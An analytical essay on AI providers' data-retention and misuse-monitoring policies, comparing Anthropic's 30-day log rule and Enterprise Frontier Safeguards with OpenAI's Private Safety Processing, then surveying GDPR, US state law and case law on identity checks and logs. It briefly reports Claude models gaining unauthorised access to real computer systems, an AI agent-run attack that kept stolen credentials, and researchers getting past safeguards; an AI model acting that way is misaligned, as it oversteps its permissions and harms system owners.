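On 9 June 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts to both models and their outputs be stored for 30 days. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule applied on every platform that offered the models and would apply to later models of similar ability, which the company calls Covered Models. For customers of Amazon's Bedrock service or Google Cloud, the stored data stayed with the cloud company.

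Most customers noticed no change. Anthropic already stored conversations on its Free, Pro and Max plans, and ordinary business accounts had a standard retention period too. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to give it up wherever they used the new models.

Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains how this works for developers. A workspace is a section of a developer account with its own settings. If a workspace has ZDR, a request to a Covered Model returns an error until an administrator turns on retention and accepts additional contract terms. Earlier requests are unaffected, but retention applies to every later request from that workspace, apparently including requests to older models, so a company that wants to limit retention to Fable has to use a separate workspace for it. Other workspaces keep ZDR and can still use earlier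 Claude models.

Anthropic justified the rule with its argument about attacks that show only across many requests, giving state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples.

In June, Anthropic also promised that employees could read a stored conversation only if its systems had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use software that prevented copying and exporting. A log that they couldn't alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

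The current wording is looser. Staff may now read a conversation if, for example, it is flagged for "potential harm", and Anthropic no longer mentions the block on copying. A flag alone can also extend storage beyond 30 days, even without an investigation, which could affect many innocent users. Anthropic may not have meant to change its practice, because its list of Covered Models still refers to a safety investigation. But that page also describes 30 days as a minimum, which the June page did not.

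### Why regulated businesses objected

Forrester told clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that the rule overrode their existing zero-retention agreements and that they could not opt out for traffic to the new models. It also warned that any software supplier could switch to Fable overnight. A hospital's data might then be kept for 30 days because its scheduling software supplier had switched models.

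Forrester was less persuasive when it linked the 30-day retention period to the 30 days of early government access in the president's executive order of 2 June. That access is to models before release, not to customers' conversations, so the match is probably a coincidence.

Anthropic later reported that regulated businesses generally accepted that monitoring was useful, but many had trouble with Anthropic storing the data and its staff reading it. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its customers and update contracts. Many firms also have rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and they already had employees who were trained and cleared for that work. This is Anthropic's own account, so it may make customers sound more sympathetic to the rule than some of them were.

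Law firms had particular reason to be cautious after Judge Rakoff's ruling on Benjamin Heppner's conversations with Claude. Heppner had used Claude without his lawyers' involvement, so the ruling didn't cover firms with negotiated contracts, but it was unlikely to reassure them.

Anthropic knew that customers would dislike the rule. Its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, said that retention could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

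### OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's revision

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, didn't adopt the same requirement. On 19 August, it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for detecting misuse across several conversations without giving OpenAI's staff access to them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said, without naming Anthropic, that some recent models required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' obligations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, and that the Wall Street Journal described the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

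Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that signs of misuse can be spread across several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A defender could ask either question, but the two together may point to an attack.

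On 1 September, thirteen days after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR for internal business applications. Anthropic kept the right to change or withdraw this option, and its real-time filters still applied.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group, whose roster includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo, had spent months working with Anthropic on the retention question. That work must have begun before OpenAI's preview, so the preview does not by itself explain why Anthropic backed down. Competition may still have influenced the timing of the announcement, or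 the decision to offer ZDR in the meantime.

### How the two designs work

Suppose someone steals a bank's API key and uses it to plan a break-in over several days, sending a few innocent-looking requests at a time.

Under EFS, each prompt and the model's output go into storage that the bank rents from Amazon or Google. Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. The bank encrypts the data with its own keys and decides which of its employees can see it. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of the traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

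If the software recognises the thief's pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team collects it, looks up the conversations in the bank's own records and decides what to do. Nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations. If the bank buys Claude through Bedrock or a service that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and keeps the data within its own systems.

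Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so two companies with EFS may have quite different protections. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the bank pays its cloud company for storing, reading and moving the data.

Private Safety Processing also lets the bank keep its conversations on infrastructure it controls. In August, OpenAI was developing a second version, in which OpenAI stores the content but only the customer has the keys. In both versions, automated systems compare related conversations. When they find a risk, the bank receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the suspected activity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account without its staff reading any of the conversations.

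If the system flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for human review even under ZDR, because US law requires the company to report such material.

If the bank thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can investigate using its own records and choose to share the relevant conversations in an appeal. This protects privacy, but a law firm might have to either show OpenAI privileged material to get its access back or accept the decision. In its September announcement, Anthropic didn't describe an appeal procedure for EFS, or explain what it learns from a flag or what happens if a customer ignores one.

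| | June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud account | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's |
| Who controls the encryption keys | The provider, or the customer if eligible | The customer | The customer |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
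| What the provider's staff learn | The content of the flagged conversation | Not explained in the announcement | Category and severity |

### What had the companies delivered by December?

Anthropic had aimed to make EFS broadly available in the autumn. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that it opened a public beta in late November. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's Foundry still to come. Only eligible organisations can join, and according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, applying doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic has also extended the temporary ZDR option to Fable 5.2, which it released two weeks before the beta.

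OpenAI planned to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a technical white paper the same month. Its developer documentation now refers to an appendix of the paper, so the paper exists, but it isn't clear whether it was published on schedule. Customers with ZDR must already set up Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber, so the system is no longer just a preview.

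OpenAI has promised to keep offering ZDR, but the documentation also lets it deny specific customers ZDR on a model after notifying them in writing. It would then keep their conversations in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, with no human review unless the law requires it. An OpenAI customer could therefore lose ZDR on a new model, much as Anthropic's customers did in June, though OpenAI would set stricter limits on who can read the logs.

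### What can outsiders verify?

Even when a conversation is encrypted with the customer's own keys, software has to decrypt it before searching it for misuse. The customer's privacy therefore depends on what that software does with the text and on who can change the software.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports that Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible but hard to verify. He also pointed out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without keeping some information. Even if OpenAI keeps no prompts, customers need to know what it does keep about them and for how long.

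Remote attestation could help. A computer's hardware signs a statement of which program it is running, and the customer can check it against a version that an independent auditor has examined. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods can provide stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone. Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining problems. Updates are a problem because they replace the program that the auditor approved.

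It is also hard to know how well either system detects misuse, because neither company gave a detection rate or a false alarm rate when it announced its design. Outsiders can't tell whether customers investigate their alerts, which matters most when the customer is the attacker. If the shell company that MiniMax used had been on EFS, it would have received the warnings about its own activity. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully which organisations may use EFS, so screening customers is an important safeguard.

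### Was the June rule an offer or a threat?

For a company with a ZDR contract, the June rule was mostly an offer. A company that refused was no worse off than before, because it could keep using the older models on the old terms. Anthropic attached its condition only to something new, unlike the federal government in the Medicaid case.

Forrester described the rule as voiding customers' agreements for the traffic it covered, which makes it sound more like a breach of contract. Whether it was one depends on what each contract promised. If a customer had negotiated ZDR for every model Anthropic might later release, the rule took away its claim to use Fable without retention, but a contract that covered only existing models gave no such claim. Either way, a developer account's administrator had to accept new terms before storage began, so the customer at least had a chance to refuse.

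The prediction baseline, which is what Anthropic would have done if it couldn't require retention, is less favourable to the company. In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR before EFS was ready. It apparently preferred selling Fable to those customers without retention to not selling it to them at all, though perhaps only for a few months.

When a hospital's software supplier adopted Fable, the supplier accepted the terms on the hospital's behalf. A hospital that disagreed with the terms had to object to the supplier or find another one, but it may not have known about the change.

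### Did Anthropic ask for more than it needed?

Storage was clearly connected to the risk. OpenAI had a commercial reason to call storage unnecessary, but it also concluded that it had to look across conversations. Pogorelec mentions an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A filter that examined one request at a time could easily have missed the connection between requests.

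Anthropic has since expanded the purpose of the storage, though. Its June page was about people misusing the models. In July, the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and by September it also wanted to detect models misbehaving on their own. This is a serious safety concern and logs are well suited to detecting it, but it isn't the reason customers accepted in June.

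EFS doesn't prove that the June rule was excessive. Whether a rule is necessary depends on which milder measures are available at the time, and EFS didn't reach a public beta until more than five months after the rule began. OpenAI was still testing its own system in August. If Anthropic had waited for a better design, customers with ZDR, including those willing to accept retention, would have had no access to Fable over the summer.

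The temporary ZDR option is better evidence that Anthropic asked for too much, because it required no new technology. In June, Anthropic could have let a group of lower-risk customers use Fable internally without retention. It could also have let those customers' own staff review flagged conversations, which would have required a way to alert them but not necessarily a new storage system.

Anthropic can reasonably reply that it knew much less about Fable in June, when the Amazon researchers got past its safeguards. By September, it had two months' more experience with the model and stronger protection against at least that attack. This justifies caution in the first few weeks, but would be a better defence of the rule if the June page had set a date for reviewing it.

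For a bank, EFS is probably the more proportionate condition even if it detects slightly less, because it removes most of the burden the bank objected to. How much less it detects is unknown. The September announcement said effective monitoring had to connect activity across accounts, but it didn't say whether EFS can do this when the accounts belong to different companies that each hold their own data.

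EFS still requires automated monitoring, though customers can choose where the data is stored and who reviews the flags. Gogia thinks OpenAI's system moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer, and this applies to EFS too. A large bank already has staff for this work, but a smaller company may have to hire them or leave alerts unread.

### Why did large companies get an alternative?

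Bargaining power explains much of it. Anthropic says it worked on EFS with more than 100 customers, and that it talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These companies had lawyers and large budgets, and from 19 August they could point to OpenAI's competing design. An individual subscriber has little leverage, because Anthropic is unlikely to notice one cancellation.

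OpenAI makes the same distinction. Axios reports that Private Safety Processing is for eligible enterprise and API customers, and that zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't apply to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that anyone who sends private data to an AI service deserves to know where the service stores it, how long it keeps it and how it uses it. According to The Stack, EFS customers can apply their own retention policies, so a bank using EFS largely decides where its data is stored and for how long. A Claude Pro subscriber depends on Anthropic for all three, and Anthropic keeps her chats for five years if she has agreed to let it train on them.

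There is a serious argument, unrelated to price, for treating business and personal accounts differently. At a bank, the person who reviews a flag is usually not the employee who triggered it. The reviewer has training, and both the bank and its regulators have reasons to want misuse stopped. On a personal account, the user would be reviewing himself. If he was planning an attack, an alert would warn him that the provider had noticed, and control of the logs would let him delete the evidence. Someone else has to review serious flags, and usually only the provider can. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting show what can be at stake when a provider decides whether to act.

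This argument justifies keeping individuals from reviewing their own flags, but not every other difference in their terms. A provider could encrypt personal conversations and let only software read them by default. A reviewer could open only conversations that triggered a serious flag, and the user could see a log of that access once any investigation had ended. For less serious flags, the provider could adopt OpenAI's enterprise appeal procedure, in which the customer decides whether to disclose the conversation, since an individual can make that choice without a security department.

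The argument is also weak for small professional practices. A lawyer who works alone handles the same kinds of secrets as a large firm, but she has no separate security team and may not qualify for EFS. A bar association or a specialist company could review alerts for many of these lawyers. That would separate the user from the reviewer, as at a bank, without giving Anthropic's staff access to their clients' files.

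## Which laws already limit what a private provider may demand?

Ordinary laws already restrict what private companies may demand of their customers, and several include tests similar to those of coercion, germaneness and proportionality. The broadest is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also covers American companies that offer services to people in the EU.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. An AI provider will usually rely on one of four: the user's consent, a contract it can't perform without the data, a legal obligation, or a "legitimate interest", whether its own or someone else's. It must also collect no more data than the purpose requires, a rule known as data minimisation.

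Under the GDPR, consent counts only if the user gives it freely. Anyone judging this must take "utmost account" of whether the company made its service depend on consent to data use that the service doesn't need (Article 7(4)). The rule therefore addresses both whether the user was pressured and whether the demand is relevant to the service, and it applies to private companies even when the state isn't involved.

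Data minimisation can rule out even a question about a customer's title. SNCF Connect, a French company that sells train tickets online, required customers to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". In *Mousse* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the company didn't need a title to sell a ticket, since it could address people politely without one. By the same reasoning, a provider that only wants to know whether a user is over 18 will struggle to justify asking for her nationality.

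### Facebook and the German competition authority

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected to Facebook requiring its users to let it collect data about them from its other services and from outside websites and apps, and link that data to their accounts. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, went to court. The German judges referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on them in 2023 in *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt*.

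The Court held that a contract makes a data use necessary only if that use is "objectively indispensable" to the main thing the user signed up for and there is no workable, less intrusive alternative. A provider can't meet this test by writing the condition into the contract or by showing that the data use is useful. Personalised content was useful to Facebook's users, but the Court doubted that a social network needed it. If a contract covers several separable services, the provider must justify the data use for each one separately.

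Legitimate interests are more flexible. The company must tell users what the interest is, show that it couldn't achieve it just as effectively by less intrusive means, and show that users' rights don't outweigh it. Personalised advertising failed this test. The Court accepted network security as a legitimate interest but told the German judges to check whether Facebook needed data from outside Facebook to keep its network safe.

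The Court held that people can validly consent to a dominant company's terms. But dominance counts against the company because it makes refusal harder and unnecessary conditions easier to impose. The company must prove that consent was free. Users must be able to refuse each unnecessary use of their data without giving up the whole service, and the company must offer those who refuse an equivalent version without that use, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Similarly, in the Medicaid case, the US Supreme Court let states refuse the new programme and keep the old one.

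### Can privacy cost extra?

In late 2023, Meta acted on the remark about a fee by letting Europeans choose between paying for a subscription and accepting behavioural advertising, which is based on tracking what people do.

The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024), from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, concluded that making users choose between consenting and paying a fee would not produce valid consent for most large platforms. A fee mustn't be so high that it deters people from refusing consent, and a platform that charges one should consider also offering a free version with less intrusive advertising. The board was especially worried about people who can neither consent nor pay, and so lose a service that matters to their social or professional lives. It also warned against turning data protection into a feature people have to pay for.

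Meta tried to have the opinion annulled. The EU General Court dismissed the case in *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v European Data Protection Board* (2025) because companies can't challenge this kind of opinion, so the board's reasoning remains untested. The European Commission separately fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 over the same choice under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on a few very large "gatekeeper" companies. Draft guidelines on that act would also require gatekeepers to get separate consent before they combine data from different services to train AI, according to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*. This requirement would apply to Google and Microsoft, which are gatekeepers.

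The board's opinion covers only behavioural advertising on large platforms, so it doesn't decide whether a provider may ask for a passport. But the board's concern about paid privacy also applies to AI. A bank can arrange for nobody at Anthropic to read its conversations, while an individual subscriber can't get this at any price.

A pending consumer law case concerns payment with personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026) summarises an opinion of 19 November by Advocate General Laila Medina. She proposes that a company may not call a service "free" if users must hand over personal data for commercial use, though the Court doesn't have to follow her advice. She would make an exception for data that a company uses exclusively to provide the service or to obey the law. A passport check purely for security might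 fall within that exception, but a requirement that users of a free chatbot allow training on their conversations probably would not.

### What could justify a passport check or a safety log?

A contract is a poor legal basis for checking the identity of ordinary users. Claude answered questions for about three years before Anthropic asked anyone for a passport, so the check can't be indispensable to that service. OpenAI could argue that vetting is part of what Daybreak members sign up for. But that argument redefines the benefit to include the condition, and the Court's focus on the main subject of the contract suggests that it would be hard to persuade.

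Legitimate interests are a better legal basis, because the GDPR's recitals give fraud prevention and network security as examples. A provider has a good chance of justifying an identity document check on this basis for a model that writes exploits, though it would still have to show that an alternative, such as an employer's confirmation, wouldn't work just as well. The check looks much harder to justify for someone who wants help with a letter.

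The same basis could support a 30-day safety log. Users' rights weigh more heavily when they couldn't reasonably expect what the company does with their data, so a clear notice about monitoring strengthens the provider's case. In the United States, a similar notice can weaken a user's claim to constitutional privacy.

Logs raise a harder problem under Article 9 of the GDPR, which generally prohibits the use of data about health, religion, politics or sex life unless a specific exception applies. Security isn't one of the exceptions. In the Facebook case, the Court added that if a company collects a mixed set of data that it can't separate at the time, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. People often tell chatbots about their illnesses. A provider might argue that users explicitly consented by typing in such details, but someone who asks for advice about a rash hasn't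 obviously agreed to a month of storage for a different purpose. No ruling appears to have settled this for chat logs.

Reporting users to the police needs a separate justification. The Court held that a private company such as Meta generally can't treat helping to prevent and prosecute crime as its own legitimate interest, because that is unrelated to its business, so the company needs a legal duty to do it. The GDPR also allows data use that protects someone's life, but the Court refused to let a commercial company rely on this "in a purely abstract and preventive manner". OpenAI would therefore have a stronger legal case for reporting a European user who had named a victim than one whose conversations merely fitted a pattern.

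Face scans fall under Article 9 too, because software that matches a selfie to a passport uses biometric data to identify a person. Unless a law specifically authorises the scan, the provider will normally need the user's explicit consent, which is freely given only if the user can get access without a scan. In 2020, France's highest administrative court upheld Alicem, a government app that used face recognition to create a digital identity, because people could reach the same public services through other logins.

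Ryanair required some customers who had booked through outside travel agents to verify their identity, in some cases with face recognition, and defended the checks as a security measure. Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry into the practice in October 2024. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority fined the airline more than €255 million for a campaign against travel agents, and it treated the checks as part of that campaign.

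The rule on face scans may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, with a new exception for biometric identity checks in which the person alone controls the biometric data or the means of using it. A face match done entirely on the person's phone would qualify, but a check in which Persona holds the selfie probably wouldn't. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed on their position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position includes safeguards for using sensitive data in biometric verification, and that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has settled its own.

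### Illinois, Colorado and California

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a user's protection depends heavily on where they live.

Before a company collects a scan of someone's "face geometry", Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) requires it to explain in writing why it wants the scan and how long it will keep the data, and to get a written release. The company must also publish a schedule for deleting the data within three years of its last contact with the person. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), where an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass, the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without proving any harm beyond the violation.

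Illinois law lets a provider require a biometric scan and turn away anyone who won't sign a consent form, as long as the provider makes the required disclosures.

Colorado goes further. Since July 2025, a company there may not refuse a good or service because a consumer won't consent to the use of a biometric identifier, unless that use is necessary to provide it. This is close to an unconstitutional conditions rule for private companies, and a chatbot doesn't need to scan a user's face to answer a question. But the rule covers only biometric data, so a company can still demand a passport if it checks the document without a face match. The state's privacy act also lets companies take proportionate steps against fraud, security incidents and illegal activity, and providers would surely rely on that. Only public officials can enforce the rule, so a user who is turned away can complain but can't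 sue under it.

California has the most explicit proportionality rule. A business may collect, use and retain personal information only as "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. State regulations direct businesses to consider the minimum information they need, the possible harm to consumers, and any safeguards against that harm.

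California's privacy agency has applied the rule to identity checks. In March 2025 it fined Honda $632,500, partly because the carmaker had demanded too many personal details from people who wanted to stop it from selling or sharing their data. That was an easier case than AI access because Honda was making it harder for people to use their right under state law to opt out. A provider that asks for identification before supplying a powerful model isn't obstructing a right in the same way.

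### Unfair practices and one-sided contracts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and deception includes broken promises. Anthropic tells users on its help page, "We ask for the minimum information required to verify your identity", and it has promised to share their identity data only in limited cases. If either statement proved false in a way that mattered to users, the FTC could bring a case even though no statute required Anthropic to make the promise.

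Unfairness is harder to prove, because the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A provider would answer that users can avoid the injury by going to a rival, so this test, too, depends on what alternatives users have.

The FTC used this power in 2023 against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The software wrongly matched thousands of customers, and staff followed some of them around shops or ordered them to leave. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years. Those customers hadn't agreed to a scan and mostly didn't know about it. An AI user knows when she is taking a selfie, but she may not know how often the software is wrong.

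As a last resort, a user can turn to contract law. A US court may refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, which usually means that one side had no meaningful choice and the term is unreasonably harsh. In *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007), Marc Bragg had bought land in the virtual world Second Life. Linden, which owned Second Life, accused him of exploiting a flaw to get the land cheaply, froze his account and kept his virtual property. A federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to enforce a contract clause requiring private arbitration. The judge relied partly on Linden's power under the contract to freeze accounts at will, and partly on the fact that Bragg had no comparable virtual world to go to instead.

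The case settled, so no court decided whether Linden had acted properly. Courts enforce most online terms, and an unconscionability argument is generally more likely to succeed against a clause that blocks lawsuits than against a request for identification. EU consumers have somewhat stronger protection, because a 1993 directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let the company, but not the consumer, end a contract at its discretion.

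| Law | Pressure on the user | Connection to the purpose | Amount demanded | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Consent must be free | Company must state specific purposes | Only what is necessary | Regulators and individuals |
| Illinois biometric law | Written release, which may be a condition of service | Company must disclose the purpose | Deadline for deletion | Individuals |
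| Colorado biometric rule | No refusal of service over biometric consent, with exceptions | Must be necessary for the service | Limited by the same necessity rule | State and local officials |
| California privacy law | No general ban on conditions | Must fit the stated purpose or the context | Reasonably necessary and proportionate | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| FTC unfairness | Injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid | No separate test | Harm must not exceed benefits | FTC |
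| Unconscionability | No meaningful choice | No separate test | Term must not be too one-sided | Individuals, in court |

### Laws that require checks

Some laws push providers to learn more about their users. US sanctions bar companies from serving certain people and places, and a company can be liable even if it didn't know whom it was serving. This gives companies a strong incentive to screen users, but screening doesn't always require a passport. In 2020, the cryptocurrency company BitGo paid $98,830 to settle claims that it had served users in places such as Crimea and Iran. It already recorded their IP addresses but hadn't used them to block anyone.

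Age rules require providers to check only whether a user is old enough. In Britain, services that provide pornography, including AI tools that generate it, have had to use "highly effective" age checks since July 2025.

US providers must also preserve the child sexual abuse material that the law requires them to report, and since 2024 they have had to keep it for a year.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring monitoring. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code of practice that accompanies the act. Its examples of how to reduce these risks include filtering inputs and outputs and restricting access to vetted users.

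A provider could cite such duties as its legal basis under the GDPR, but only for the processing they require. In the Facebook case, the Court told the German judges to check whether Meta had a duty to store data in advance in case the authorities asked for it. A company that must answer warrants doesn't therefore have to keep everything a warrant might cover. The AI Act's duty is similarly general and doesn't require a provider to copy anyone's passport, so legitimate interests remain the safer basis for most checks.

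### The mayor and the newspaper boxes

Fair conditions do little good if the provider can refuse people who meet them. The leading American case on this began in Lakewood, Ohio, where newspapers needed a yearly permit from the mayor to put vending boxes on the pavement. The mayor had to give reasons for refusing a permit but could choose almost any reason, and could add any other terms that seemed "necessary and reasonable". The *Plain Dealer*, a Cleveland newspaper, sued without applying for a permit.

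In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper by four votes to three. Justice Brennan, who also wrote *Speiser*, saw two dangers in unlimited discretion. A newspaper that needs the mayor's approval every year may avoid criticizing the mayor, even if the mayor never threatens it. And without a standard for judging refusals, no court can tell whether the mayor refused for a bad reason. In dissent, Justice White returned to the "greater power" argument, saying that the city could have banned the newspaper boxes altogether.

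OpenAI's terms for trusted cybersecurity access gave the company a similar power. In August 2026, the terms appeared in English in *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of OpenAI's application form. They let OpenAI take any action it considered necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services "or its business". It could suspend a customer without a refund, ask for more documents, or make further use depend on "additional requirements or limitations". OpenAI has since revised the form for what is now Daybreak, so the clause may have changed.

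The words "or its business" matter most because they cover commercial reasons as well as safety. Under this clause, OpenAI could add a condition unrelated to cyberattacks.

The criteria for access were also loose. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company considered identity, risk and intended use, as well as the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A researcher who had published embarrassing flaws in OpenAI's products might wonder how the company would apply that last criterion. There is no evidence that OpenAI has rejected anyone for this reason, but an outsider couldn't tell if it had, which was Brennan's point.

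*Lakewood* doesn't bind OpenAI, and a private company has good reasons to keep some discretion. Attackers would study any complete list of criteria, and a new kind of attack may call for a new requirement at short notice. But Brennan wanted a standard, which needn't reveal how a provider detects attackers. OpenAI could limit the clause to security reasons and promise to explain new requirements without disclosing its methods.

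### What happens after a refusal?

In October 2026, OpenAI's help article on organisation checks stated that "Verification results cannot be manually overridden". Some people may still get another chance, since OpenAI says the notice to the user will explain any available retry or appeal. A shorter page on identity checks, from July, offers help with problems but says that OpenAI can't make exceptions.

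Complaints on the company's forum suggest what this can mean in practice, though they give only the users' side. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer describes using a Taiwanese identity card. The developer says the system reported a mismatch and locked because the card was in Chinese and the OpenAI account was in English. The developer then changed the account name to match a passport but had no way to submit the passport. Another user, ryanlldridge, had sent a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical document. A reply on the forum said that a rejected organisation can become ineligible to try again.

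Anthropic's stated process is more forgiving. A user gets several attempts and can try a different document. If those fail, the user can write in through a help form, and Anthropic promises to "take a look". A banned user can appeal through a separate form, which goes to Anthropic's safeguards team. Anthropic doesn't give a deadline, promise reasons or say who makes the final decision, but someone with a Taiwanese card could at least ask a human to look at it.

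This difference may have legal consequences in the EU. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. Companies may still automate such decisions where a contract requires it, the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human involvement, give their side and contest the result. A company can't easily avoid these rules by hiring another firm to run the software. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a credit score itself counts as a decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

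Losing an optional feature probably isn't serious enough to count, but losing a paid account that someone needs for work might be. An Austrian case suggests the contract need not be large. A phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. If the credit agency thought this would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

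If Article 22 applies, OpenAI would have trouble defending a result that nobody can override, or its statement that it can't give further details about a decision. But OpenAI may have reviewers the article doesn't mention, or a separate process for Europeans. The GDPR also protects people, not companies, so a rejected business would have a weaker claim than its owner, whose face and passport the software checked.

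The EU's Digital Services Act gives chatbot users only limited protection against identity checks. It requires services that host users' content to give reasons when they suspend an account over that content, and online platforms must also offer an appeal that isn't decided by software alone. A chatbot that saves conversations may count as a host, but a platform must also spread users' content to the public, which private chats don't do. A failed passport check also isn't a dispute about content. The act fits search features more closely. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the 45 million at which the Commission can impose the act's strictest duties on a search engine.

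Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22, letting companies automate more decisions if they offer similar safeguards. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the British regulator is preparing a statutory code on automated decisions. Ten developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have made or promised changes to how they handle personal data in Britain. Some of these changes should make it easier for people to use their rights.

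The GDPR probably doesn't protect the Russian subscriber in New Zealand, but New Zealand's Privacy Act covers foreign companies that do business there. The act forbids them to require identifying information when their purpose doesn't need it. Since November 2025, a separate code has required new biometric checks to be effective and proportionate, and has allowed them only when no reasonable alternative poses less risk to privacy. New Zealand's Human Rights Act generally prohibits refusing someone a service because of their nationality. The subscriber can ask Anthropic for the personal information it holds about them, which might explain the suspension, and can complain to the Privacy Commissioner if Anthropic refuses.
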